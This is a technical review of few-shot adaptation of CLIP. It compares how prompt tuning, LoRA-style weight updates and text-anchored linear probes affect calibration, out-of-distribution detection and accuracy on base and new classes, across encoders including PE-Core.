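Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, tuned prompts with seven methods on the base halves of the usual 11 datasets, using a ViT-B/16 image encoder and 16 images per class, and measured ECE on both halves. Wang, Li and Wei (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, ran a similar test with nine methods. So did *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, from February 2026, with seven. The average ECE, in points, was:

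| Study | Zero-shot: base | Zero-shot: new | CoOp: base | CoOp: new | KgCoOp: base | KgCoOp: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.58 | 4.43 | 2.95 | 13.84 | 5.83 | 4.36 |
| 2025 | 3.58 | 4.61 | 3.07 | 14.58 | 5.82 | 4.48 |
| February 2026 | 3.58 | 4.43 | 6.35 | 12.45 | 6.02 | 3.71 |

CoOp roughly tripled the error on new classes in all three studies. In the 2024 results, CoOp's error was highest on aircraft (28.4 points) and textures (26.9), but on pets it was lower than zero-shot CLIP's (1.8 against 3.4). *M-PFT* (October 2026) reports 12.63 for CoOp on ten datasets, which is exactly the February average with ImageNet left out, so it isn't a fourth measurement.

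The studies differ on whether CoOp is underconfident on base classes. The February study describes prompt-tuned models as underconfident there, whereas Wang, Li and Wei find this for KgCoOp but consider CoOp well calibrated. Much of CoOp's average ECE in the February study comes from the aircraft dataset, where its ECE was 25.7 points and its accuracy was 35.2%. Without aircraft, CoOp's average falls to 4.4, not far above zero-shot CLIP's 3.6. CoOp's mean confidence on aircraft would be about 10% if it were consistently underconfident, or about 61% if it were consistently overconfident. Overconfidence seems more likely for a prompt fitted to a few images per class.

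### How confidence comes apart from accuracy

Tuning can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, while confidence also depends on the size of its lead. Suppose only two classes are plausible, and the cosine similarity of the first is 0.02 higher. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before the softmax, so the first class gets a probability of 88%. If tuning doubles every difference between classes, the lead grows to 0.04 and the probability to 98%, but the ranking and the accuracy stay the same. If 88% of such answers are correct, the model was well calibrated on them before tuning and is now overconfident by 10 percentage points.

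Wang, Li and Wei argue that CoOp's training raises confidence by spreading the text vectors apart. Cross-entropy loss falls as the correct class's lead over the others grows, and since the image vectors are fixed, training can only enlarge that lead by moving the text vectors. They measured the average distance from each text vector to its nearest neighbours and found that CoOp increased it for both base and new classes. On base classes, accuracy rises along with confidence, so the model stays calibrated. KgCoOp's penalty prevents most of the spreading, so confidence stays near the zero-shot level while accuracy on base classes improves, which leaves the model underconfident.

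The February study describes the problem in terms of margins, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It reports that prompt tuning shrinks margins on base classes and inflates them on new ones. The result for new classes agrees with Wang, Li and Wei, but the result for base classes doesn't fit their measurements of CoOp, in which the highest-scoring class increased its lead on both base and new classes.

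Spreading vectors are probably not the main cause of CoOp's overconfidence in the 2025 results. CoOp's accuracy on new classes was 61.7%, against 74.3% for zero-shot CLIP. Because ECE is at least as large as the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, CoOp's mean confidence was at most 76.3%, and zero-shot CLIP's was at least 69.7%. Confidence therefore rose by at most 6.6 points while accuracy fell by 12.6, so the overconfidence came mostly from a drop in accuracy without a matching drop in confidence. In the February results, accuracy fell by only 6 points, so rising confidence could explain more of the overconfidence there.

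### Corrections

The usual remedy for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number chosen on held-out labelled images. This can't change the top class. It also can't repair both halves at once, as the first two rows of this table show:

| Correction to CoOp | ECE on base classes | ECE on new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature chosen on base classes | 2.95 → 2.57 | 13.84 → 12.95 |
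| Temperature chosen on new classes | 2.95 → 13.05 | 13.84 → 7.56 |
| Distance-aware calibration (DAC) | 2.95 → 2.95 | 13.84 → 7.00 |
| Dynamic outlier regularisation (DOR) | 3.07 → 2.67 | 14.58 → 6.49 |
| Margin and moment penalties | 6.35 → 2.93 | 12.45 → 4.79 |

DAC, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives each new class its own temperature. It relies on their observation that the tuned model is most overconfident about names whose text vectors lie far from those of the base classes. Let d be the average distance from a new class to its five nearest base classes before tuning, and d′ the same distance afterwards. When the model predicts that class, DAC multiplies all the scores by

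γ = exp(−d′) / exp(−d)

If the distance for "fox" has increased from 0.6 to 1.0, γ is 0.67 and CLIP's scale drops from 100 to 67. In the two-class example, a lead of 0.04 then gives a probability of 94% instead of 98%. The method needs only the class names, so it works for a class someone just typed in.

DOR changes the training instead. KgCoOp's penalty covers only the base classes, whereas DOR applies a similar one to other words:

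loss = cross-entropy + λ · (1 − average cosine between tuned and zero-shot text vectors)

The average covers nouns from the dictionary WordNet that resemble the base classes but aren't among them. Training draws a fresh batch of these nouns at every step, which constrains the prompt on many names outside the base classes. Randomly chosen nouns worked nearly as well, with an error of 7.33 points on new classes, and removing every test class from the list of nouns raised the error only to 6.77. DOR also raised accuracy on new classes from 61.7% to 72.0%, which must account for part of the better calibration.

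The February correction adds two terms to the loss. With m for the margin of each training image, and μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of the text vectors, they are

−α · mean(m) + β · variance(m)

‖μ − μ⁰‖² + ‖Σ − Σ⁰‖²

where the superscript 0 marks zero-shot CLIP. The first favours margins that are large but even. The second keeps the centre and spread of the text vectors close to the original ones, while individual vectors can still move. In a test with MaPLe, the second term seems to do the work on new classes. The paper prints an average ECE of 5.09 for the margin term alone, but the ten figures behind it average 6.15, the same as for MaPLe without any correction. Adding the second term brought the average down to 4.48.

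The improvement on base classes is harder to judge. In the same comparison, CoOp's base accuracy was 81.0% without correction and 83.1% with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, so the rows must come from different training runs, which may also explain some of the differences in ECE. The corrected ECE of 2.93 is also nearly the same as the value Wang and colleagues measured for CoOp without correction.

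### Calibration on classes from the training set

Tu and colleagues found CoOp well calibrated on ImageNet and on shifted datasets that share its class names, so CoOp had trained on every class in the test. Their result is comparable to the base-class columns above, where two of the three studies agree with it.

A smaller disagreement remains over unfamiliar images. When Wang, Li and Wei tuned CoOp on ImageNet, its ECE there fell from 1.9 to 1.1 points, but its average ECE over the four standard variants rose from 4.8 to 7.2. ECE nearly doubled on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, from 8.3 to 15.3, but fell from 3.5 to 0.8 on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R. A change of a few points may be hard to detect against the trend that Tu and colleagues used for comparison.

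### Recognising images outside the list

Out-of-distribution detection asks whether an image belongs to any of the listed classes at all. The model computes a score and rejects the image if the score is below a threshold. Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, compared three scores:

- Maximum similarity (MS) is the highest cosine between the image and any class.
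- Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is CLIP's ordinary confidence, at a scale of 100.
- Maximum concept matching (MCM) is the top softmax probability at a different scale, chosen for the task and usually much lower.

A high scale makes the score depend almost entirely on the closest competing classes. For example, a classifier for 37 pet breeds might be given two photographs. The first shows a beagle and has a cosine of 0.30 with both "beagle" and "basset hound", and 0.20 with the other 35 breeds. The second shows a car and has a cosine of 0.20 with one breed and 0.15 with the other 36.

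| Score | Beagle | Car |
|---|---|---|
| MS | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| MSP (scale 100) | 50% | 80% |
| MCM (scale 1) | 2.97% | 2.84% |

Uncertainty between two breeds lowers MSP, so MSP can wrongly reject a picture of a pet as showing no pet. At a scale of 1, all the breeds contribute to the score, and the beagle stands out from the average by more than the car does.

Two measures are common, and both depend only on how the scores rank the images. AUROC measures how well the scores separate images of the listed classes from images of other classes. FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95% recall, is the share of images from other classes that the model accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of images from the listed classes, so a lower value is better.

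Ming and Li trained on 16 images per class and used nature photographs, scenes and textures as outside images. Average FPR95 was:

| Listed classes | MCM: zero-shot | MCM: CoOp | MSP: zero-shot | MSP: CoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food101 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 14.1% | 23.2% |
| OxfordPets | 3.0% | 0.8% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| StanfordCars | 0.1% | 0.05% | 14.6% | 17.9% |
| Caltech101 | 15.3% | 6.4% | 17.9% | 26.7% |

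CoOp was better than zero-shot CLIP at rejecting images from unknown classes on all four datasets when the score was maximum concept matching (MCM). With ordinary confidence, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), it was worse on three of the four, even though the prompts and images were the same. On StanfordCars, CoOp raised classification accuracy from 65% to 79% but was worse at rejecting unknown classes by MSP.

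Ming and Li explain the gains by the angles between image and text vectors. On Caltech101, tuning reduced the angle between images of listed classes and their nearest text vector by a few degrees, and slightly increased it for images of unlisted classes. They recommend prompt learning with MCM, though prompt learning came first only on Caltech101, where CoCoOp had an FPR95 of 5.0%. Tip-Adapter, which needs no training and compares an image with stored training images as well as the class names, beat CoOp on all four datasets when both used MCM. On pets, it accepted 0.2% of images from unlisted classes.

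On ImageNet, a harder test, Ming and Li measured an FPR95 of 37.7% for CoOp with MCM. *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a similar 37.5%, compared with 42.8% for zero-shot CLIP, and AUROC rose from 90.8% to 91.6%. About 70% of this 16-shot improvement came from one of the four sets of outside images. With one training image per class, CoOp did worse than zero-shot CLIP on both measures.

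A better scoring method can help as much as tuning. *COOkeD* (2025) explains that GL-MCM adds the similarity between local parts of the image and the class names. GL-MCM lowered zero-shot CLIP's FPR95 on ImageNet to 35.5%, which was better than CoOp with MCM, but its AUROC of 90.8% was worse. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) also found that CoOp did worse than zero-shot GL-MCM in many cases.

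The same was true of LoCoOp, a version of CoOp made for this task. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025), LoCoOp treats parts of the training images as outside images and trains the prompt to keep them away from the class names. Comparisons between the two methods can confuse the effect of the prompt with the effect of the score. In *Prompt Optimization Meets Subspace Representation Learning for Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, CoOp uses the MCM score and LoCoOp uses GL-MCM.

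Most of these outside images are easy to recognise as unknown, since a pond or a brick wall looks nothing like a car. Unknown classes that resemble the known ones are harder to detect. In the DeCoOp experiments, CoOp was worse than zero-shot CLIP at telling base classes from new ones in the same dataset.

### Acting on a threshold

A system might accept any answer with at least 80% confidence and send the rest to a person. If its developers check this threshold on the classes used for tuning, it will probably look safe. Wang and colleagues report that on new texture classes, when CoOp's confidence was between 80% and 90%, it exceeded accuracy by 41.6 points, so fewer than half of those answers were right. Above 90% confidence, the gap was 18.6 points. DAC reduced the two gaps to 11.4 points and about −1 point. Without such a correction, the threshold needs to be checked on labelled images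 of the new classes, which someone who has only typed in a class name doesn't have.

Images from outside the listed classes are a separate risk, which grows as they become more common. CoOp's FPR95 on ImageNet is 37.5%, so a system that accepts 95% of images from the listed classes also accepts 37.5% of images from outside them. If one image in ten comes from outside the list, about 4% of the accepted images will belong to no listed class. If half do, the share rises to 28%.

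It is hard for one score both to reject images outside the listed classes and to estimate the chance that an answer is right. MCM is usually the better score for rejection, but its values can't be read as that chance. With 37 classes and a scale of 1, both photographs in the pet example score about 3%. A system can use MCM, with a threshold set on images of the listed classes, to decide whether to answer, and a corrected softmax probability to decide whether the answer needs checking.

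## Comparisons with other ways to adapt CLIP, and with stronger encoders

People usually freeze CLIP's encoders because training them on a few images per class can ruin them. But small, careful updates to their weights give higher accuracy than CoOp on both base and new classes. Switching to a newer encoder can raise accuracy more than either CoOp or these updates.

### The 18% baseline

In the original CoOp experiments, Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on 16 ImageNet images per class. The fine-tuned model reached 18.28% accuracy, compared with 58.18% for the hand-written prompt and 62.95% for CoOp.

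They didn't report the learning rate, the number of training steps or which classifier they put on top of the encoder for this run. Before fine-tuning, the encoder's image vectors were good enough for a linear probe to reach 55.87%, three times the accuracy of the fine-tuned model. If the classifier consisted of CLIP's own text vectors, the model started at 58.18% and would have kept that score with no training. The 40-point loss means this run badly damaged the encoder, perhaps because the steps were too large or too many for 16,000 images. The result isn't evidence against fine-tuning with smaller steps, fewer trained weights or a penalty on large changes.

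Results like this one nevertheless encouraged the belief that few-shot fine-tuning corrupts what CLIP learned in pre-training. In *Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning via Simple Parameter-Efficient Modification*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2024) dispute this and argue that it matters which weights are fine-tuned.

### Small updates to the encoders

Zanella and Ben Ayed (2024), in *Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune language models. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

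W′ = W + γ · B · A

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 numbers, but at rank 2, A and B have only 3,072 between them. B starts at zero, so training begins with the original CLIP. Their method, CLIP-LoRA, applies this to three attention matrices in every layer of both encoders, for a total of about 184,000 trained numbers. The prompt stays "a photo of a", and the training settings are the same for every dataset.

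With 16 images per class and all classes in the training set, CLIP-LoRA averaged 83.0% over the usual 11 datasets, compared with 80.0% for CoOp. More than half of this difference came from the aircraft dataset (54.7% against 43.2%) and EuroSAT (92.1% against 85.0%). A prompt can't restore details that the image vectors leave out, so updating the image encoder may be especially useful on these datasets.

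CLIP-LoRA also trained faster on ImageNet, taking 50 minutes compared with two hours for CoOp. This is probably partly because CLIP-LoRA processes 256,000 images, while CoOp usually makes 50 passes over the training set, which amounts to 800,000 images.

*Rethinking Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Two Stages* (Farina, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP-LoRA reached 85.32% on base classes and 70.63% on new ones in the standard test of new classes. Its new-class accuracy is 7.4 points higher than CoOp's, although it trains 90 times as many parameters as a prompt with four context tokens, but still 3.6 points lower than zero-shot CLIP's. On new texture classes, zero-shot CLIP scored 59.9%, CoOp 41.2% and CLIP-LoRA 62.8%. On Food101, CLIP-LoRA scored more than 3 points below zero-shot CLIP on both base and new classes.

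Farina and colleagues then tracked accuracy on held-out images of base and new classes while training on only the base classes of the texture and aircraft datasets. They trained either LoRA, the encoders' bias terms, or the LayerNorm parameters, which rescale and shift the activations inside each layer. At first, accuracy rose on both base and new classes. Later it kept rising on base classes but fell on new ones. This decline began much later with the LayerNorm parameters than with LoRA or the bias terms.

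Their method, 2SFS, therefore trains in two stages:

1. For the first 60% of the steps, it trains the LayerNorm parameters of both encoders, about 61,000 numbers.
2. It then freezes both encoders and trains a linear classifier for the base classes, starting from their text vectors.

The adapted text encoder produces the vector for a new class, so users can still add a class just by typing its name. 2SFS averaged 85.55% on base classes and 75.48% on new ones, the latter 1.3 points above zero-shot CLIP.

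The same schedule also helps CoOp. When Farina and colleagues stopped prompt tuning after 30% of the steps and then trained a classifier for the base classes, accuracy rose from 63.22% to 68.27% on new classes and from 82.69% to 83.49% on base classes. Stopping early recovered nearly half of the accuracy CoOp had lost on new classes, without any penalty for moving away from the hand-written prompt. On EuroSAT, however, accuracy on new classes fell from 54.7% to 50.8%.

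It is hard to know when to stop, because the turning point can be seen only with labelled images of new classes. Farina and colleagues chose 60% as the stopping point based on the harmonic mean on ImageNet, and used it for every dataset. This was probably too late for EuroSAT, which has only five base classes. Training with one image at a time instead of 32 raised the harmonic mean on EuroSAT from 79.3% to 84.3%.

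CLIPFit, by Li, Zhong and colleagues, trains the LayerNorm parameters of the image encoder and selected bias terms of the text encoder. It also penalises text vectors for moving away from those of zero-shot CLIP, much as KgCoOp does. When they trained all the bias terms instead, the model learned the base classes but could do poorly on new ones. *CLIP’s Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* trains only the last matrix of the image encoder, also with a penalty on its distance from the original.

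### Frozen and updated weights compared

*MMLoP* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2026) keeps CLIP's weights frozen and adds four trained tokens to each of the first nine layers of both encoders. Within a layer, all four tokens are multiples of a single vector, so the method trains only 11,500 numbers. Several penalties keep its image vectors, text vectors and predictions close to those of zero-shot CLIP.

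With a ViT-B/16 image encoder and 16 images per base class, the averages are:

| Method | What training changes | Base classes | New classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | Nothing | 69.3% | 74.2% | 71.7% |
| CoOp | Context tokens | 82.7% | 63.2% | 71.7% |
| KgCoOp | Context tokens, with a penalty | 80.7% | 73.6% | 77.0% |
| CLIP-LoRA | Low-rank updates in both encoders | 85.3% | 70.6% | 77.3% |
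| CLIPFit | Some biases and LayerNorm, with a penalty | 83.7% | 74.8% | 79.0% |
| MMLoP | Prompts in both encoders, with penalties | 83.8% | 76.0% | 79.7% |
| 2SFS | LayerNorm, then a classifier | 85.6% | 75.5% | 80.2% |

Updating the weights seems to help somewhat on base classes, where CLIP-LoRA and 2SFS lead. On new classes, it matters more whether a penalty or an early stop limits the training. CoOp and CLIP-LoRA, the two methods with neither, have the lowest new-class scores. Ghiasvand and colleagues raised the new-class score of MMLoP's low-rank prompts from 71.4% to 74.5% by adding penalties, and two further changes produced the rest of the gain.

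The harmonic mean slightly overstates 2SFS's performance, because the standard test never scores an image against both the trained classifier's weights and the text vectors of new classes.

### Encoders of the same size

Comparisons between methods can easily become comparisons between encoders. Farina and colleagues ran the few-shot test with three versions of CLIP. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are similar in size, but ViT-B/16 cuts the image into smaller patches, while ViT-L/14 is a much larger network. With 16 images per class, average accuracy was:

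| Image encoder | Zero-shot | CoOp | CLIP-LoRA | 2SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 61.8% | 75.7% | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 65.1% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 82.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 72.2% | 84.6% | 86.9% | 87.1% |

CLIP-LoRA beats CoOp by 2 to 3 points with every encoder, but CoOp with ViT-L/14 beats CLIP-LoRA with ViT-B/16.

The same caution applies to new classes. With ViT-L/14, 2SFS has a harmonic mean of 84.1%, well above every ViT-B/16 method in the previous table. But its accuracy on new classes is 79.6%, slightly below the 80.1% of zero-shot CLIP with the same encoder. With ViT-B/32, 2SFS is also slightly less accurate than zero-shot CLIP on new classes. 2SFS therefore mostly preserves CLIP's accuracy on new classes, and its gain with ViT-B/16 doesn't seem typical.

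### How many images a class name is worth

Most few-shot methods for CLIP start from the text vectors and correct them using the training images. Bensaid and colleagues estimated how much weight to give the text.

Suppose that each class has a true centre m in the shared vector space. Its image vectors scatter around m with variance s² in every direction, and the text vector w of its name misses m with variance t². (This s is unrelated to the scale in CLIP's softmax.) For n images with the average vector x̄, the most likely centre is the m that minimises

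n · ‖x̄ − m‖² / s² + ‖w − m‖² / t²

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so

n · (x̄ − m) / s² + (w − m) / t² = 0

Multiplying by s² and solving for m gives

m = (n · x̄ + k · w) / (n + k), with k = s²/t²

The name therefore counts as much as k labelled images. k is large if the images of a class vary widely, and small if the name's vector lies far from theirs. With k = 4, the name gets 80% of the weight when there is one labelled image, 50% when there are four, and 20% when there are 16.

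To measure k, Bensaid and colleagues classified each image by the nearest class centre and found the value that gave the best accuracy on validation images. Among the contrastive models, k was 4 for CLIP with ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 and for the later SigLIP and SigLIP 2. It was 8 for MetaCLIP and for two sizes of PE-Core, a model from 2025. For DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone and connected to text afterwards with only 12 million captions, k was 1.

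All these values are powers of two, so the search was probably coarse. Estimating k from the training images, through s² and t², works less well than searching for it. With CLIP, accuracy over 2 to 16 shots averaged 67.9% with images only, 70.9% with the estimated k and 73.8% with the best k. The derivation assumes equal noise in all directions, but in contrastive models the gap between texts and images lies mostly in a few directions. This inflates t² and makes the estimate of k too low. The values of 4 to 8 are therefore useful weights for the text rather than measured ratios of variances.

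### A linear probe anchored to the text

Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, found that few-shot methods beat a simple linear probe only when researchers tune their settings on each target task. Bensaid and colleagues improved the probe itself by giving it the class names. Their version is a linear classifier on frozen image vectors with the loss

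[Σ L(images) + q · Σ L(names)] / (C · (n + q)) + (λ/2n) · ‖W − W⁰‖²

L is the cross-entropy, C is the number of classes and W is the classifier's weights. W⁰ contains the text vectors, multiplied by CLIP's scale. The class names enter the loss in two ways. In the first term, each text vector is an extra training example that counts as q images. The second term pulls the weights towards the text vectors, less strongly as the number of images grows.

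The loss is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the result doesn't depend on a learning rate. Bensaid and colleagues chose one q and one λ for each encoder, using validation images from the ten datasets other than ImageNet, and used those values for every dataset and number of shots.

The choice between the two ways of adding the text barely affects the probe's accuracy. With the larger PE-Core encoder, the probe scored 87.1% with one image per class and 91.4% with 16, compared with 87.2% and 91.4% without the extra training examples.

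### Prompt form and text anchoring

CoOp differs from a plain linear probe in two respects. It starts with the information in the class names, and it can change the class vectors only through a shared context. The anchored probe uses the names too, but adjusts each class freely, so it helps to separate the two. On CLIP with ViT-B/16, average accuracy over the 11 datasets was:

| Shots | Plain linear probe | CoOp | Anchored probe | CLIP-LoRA |
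|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.8% | 67.6% | 71.1% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 58.0% | 70.8% | 73.6% | 75.5% |
| 4 | 68.0% | 74.0% | 76.5% | 77.4% |
| 8 | 74.5% | 76.8% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
| 16 | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |

With one image per class, the plain probe trails CoOp by 22 points and the anchored probe by 25. CoOp's advantage with few images can therefore come entirely from the class names. The shared context isn't needed for that advantage and may even lower accuracy by a few points. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because only the anchored probe's figures come from Bensaid and colleagues' own runs.

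The result is similar on shifted images. After training on 16 ImageNet images per class, the anchored probe averaged 58.5% on the four standard ImageNet variants, compared with 59.3% for CoOp and 57.2% for zero-shot CLIP. The plain linear probe had scored 46.3% in the 2021 test, so anchoring to the text closes about 94% of the plain probe's gap to CoOp. Most of the remaining 0.8 points comes from the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, where CoOp scored 49.7% and the anchored probe 47.6%. On ImageNet itself, the anchored probe was slightly better, at 72.1% to CoOp's 71.5%. The prompt form may add a little robustness, but most of CoOp's advantage over the plain probe comes from using the text.

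The anchored probe, however, learns nothing that it could apply to new classes. Bensaid and colleagues tried predicting a new class's weights from those of base classes with similar names. They also tried training one probe on all the classes, with each new class's name as its only example. Neither method did better than zero-shot classification on validation images, so they use zero-shot classification for new classes. A shared context can also be applied to new classes, so it might improve on zero-shot classification.

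### Prompt tuning on PE-Core

On CLIP, prompt tuning in the text encoder alone has rarely taken that chance. Bensaid and colleagues tested it again on the PE-Core encoder that matches CLIP's ViT-B/16 in size. They used the standard split into base and new classes, with 16 images per base class:

| Method on PE-Core | Base classes | New classes | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored probe for base classes, zero-shot for new ones | 89.8% | 85.8% | 87.8% |
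| CoOp | 89.2% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| KgCoOp | 88.6% | 86.8% | 87.7% |
| PromptSRC | 90.2% | 86.3% | 88.2% |

CoOp again lost accuracy on new classes, but only 4.5 points, compared with 11 on CLIP in 2022. KgCoOp scored 1.0 point above zero-shot classification, after scoring 0.6 points below it on CLIP. KgCoOp's gain is some of the better evidence that a shared context can help classify images under names outside the training set, even when the image encoder is unchanged. However, the gain is small and is an average over 11 datasets.

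PromptSRC's gain of 0.5 points is less certain. According to the paper's appendix, training was unstable on PE-Core, and in 20 runs the loss returned to the level of random guessing. Bensaid and colleagues repeated each of these runs once and left out the 14 that failed again, which favours PromptSRC. Its averages come from one valid random seed, while those for CoOp and KgCoOp come from three. All three methods also used settings designed for CLIP.

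How much accuracy CoOp loses on new classes also depends on the encoder. On SigLIP, it lost only 1.0 point, falling from 80.7% to 79.7%. But it reached just 82.5% on SigLIP's base classes, about the same as on the weaker CLIP, so the training may have changed the prompt less.

CLIP-LoRA, which updates the encoder's weights, compares less favorably with the anchored probe on PE-Core than on CLIP. On CLIP, it beat the probe at every training size. On PE-Core, it was 0.6 points ahead with one image per class, but 0.6 to 1.6 points behind with more. Here too, the settings came from CLIP, and better ones might reverse the order.

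### How much comes from better encoders

Changing the encoder and adding training images correct some of the same mistakes, so their contributions depend on the order in which one counts them. These are the averages over the 11 datasets:

| Encoder | Zero-shot | Anchored probe, 16 shots |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 65.3% | 81.4% |
| PE-Core ViT-B/16 | 79.7% | 88.0% |
| PE-Core ViT-L/14 | 83.8% | 91.4% |

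Accuracy rises by 22.7 points from zero-shot CLIP to the trained probe on the smaller PE-Core. Switching encoders adds 14.4 of these points if done before training on the images, but only 6.6 if done after.

Even 6.6 points is a large difference in this research. Bensaid and colleagues collected results from 74 papers, and the best 16-shot average on CLIP ViT-B/16 was 86.8%, 6.8 points above CoOp. Replacing the encoder and keeping a simple probe therefore improves accuracy about as much as the best of these methods improved on CoOp. PE-Core reaches 79.7% without any training images, close to the 80.0% that CoOp reaches on CLIP with 16 images per class.

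The encoder matters even more for new classes and shifted images. Zero-shot accuracy on new classes rises from 74.2% with CLIP to 85.8% with PE-Core. Among the compared CLIP methods that used no extra data, the best reached 79.7%. On the ImageNet variants, the anchored probe averages 70.3% on PE-Core, compared with 61.6% for the best CLIP method.

Some of this progress may come from training data that resembles the benchmarks. Bensaid and colleagues partially checked this for image-only encoders, which they combine with models like CLIP by joining the two image vectors. Adding DINOv3 to MetaCLIP raised 16-shot accuracy from 83.5% to 87.6%. But DINOv3's developers had collected images similar to those in certain seed datasets, and they haven't said which datasets. Adding Web-SSL instead gave 85.9%. Web-SSL learned from the same pool of images as MetaCLIP, with duplicates of benchmark images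 removed. More than half of the gain therefore remained with the cleaner data, although Web-SSL is also larger than the version of DINOv3 used here. There is no such check for PE-Core.

### When prompt tuning is still a sensible choice

If the list of classes is fixed, the anchored probe is usually the better option. It is more accurate than CoOp with CLIP, and slightly more accurate on base classes with PE-Core. With 16 images per class and the image vectors already computed, it also trained in about 0.1 seconds per dataset on a consumer graphics card, compared with a median of 32 minutes for CoOp and 45 minutes for CLIP-LoRA on the same card. For specialised subjects such as aircraft, where CLIP's image vectors miss important details, updating or replacing the image encoder is likely to help more than any prompt.

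Prompt tuning makes more sense when users will keep adding classes by name. On PE-Core, KgCoOp and the anchored probe have nearly the same harmonic mean, but KgCoOp does better on new classes and the probe on base classes. KgCoOp also uses the same prompt to produce every class vector, whereas the probe would combine trained weights for base classes with untrained text vectors for new ones. Parisot and colleagues found that mixing trained and untrained names in this way lowered accuracy on some datasets. Bensaid and colleagues scored base and new classes separately, so it isn't known which method would do better on a combined list.

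Another reason to tune only the text prompt is that stored image vectors remain usable. A photo archive that has already encoded millions of pictures can use a new prompt without encoding them again, and can keep different prompts for different tasks. With CLIP-LoRA, 2SFS or prompts in the image encoder, it would have to encode every picture again for each task. The anchored probe also avoids re-encoding, but it improves only the classes that have training images.

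Switching to a newer encoder also requires re-encoding the archive, but only once for all tasks. For anyone who can do that, hand-written prompts with the new encoder are worth trying first, since they need no labelled images and may already be more accurate than a tuned prompt on CLIP.
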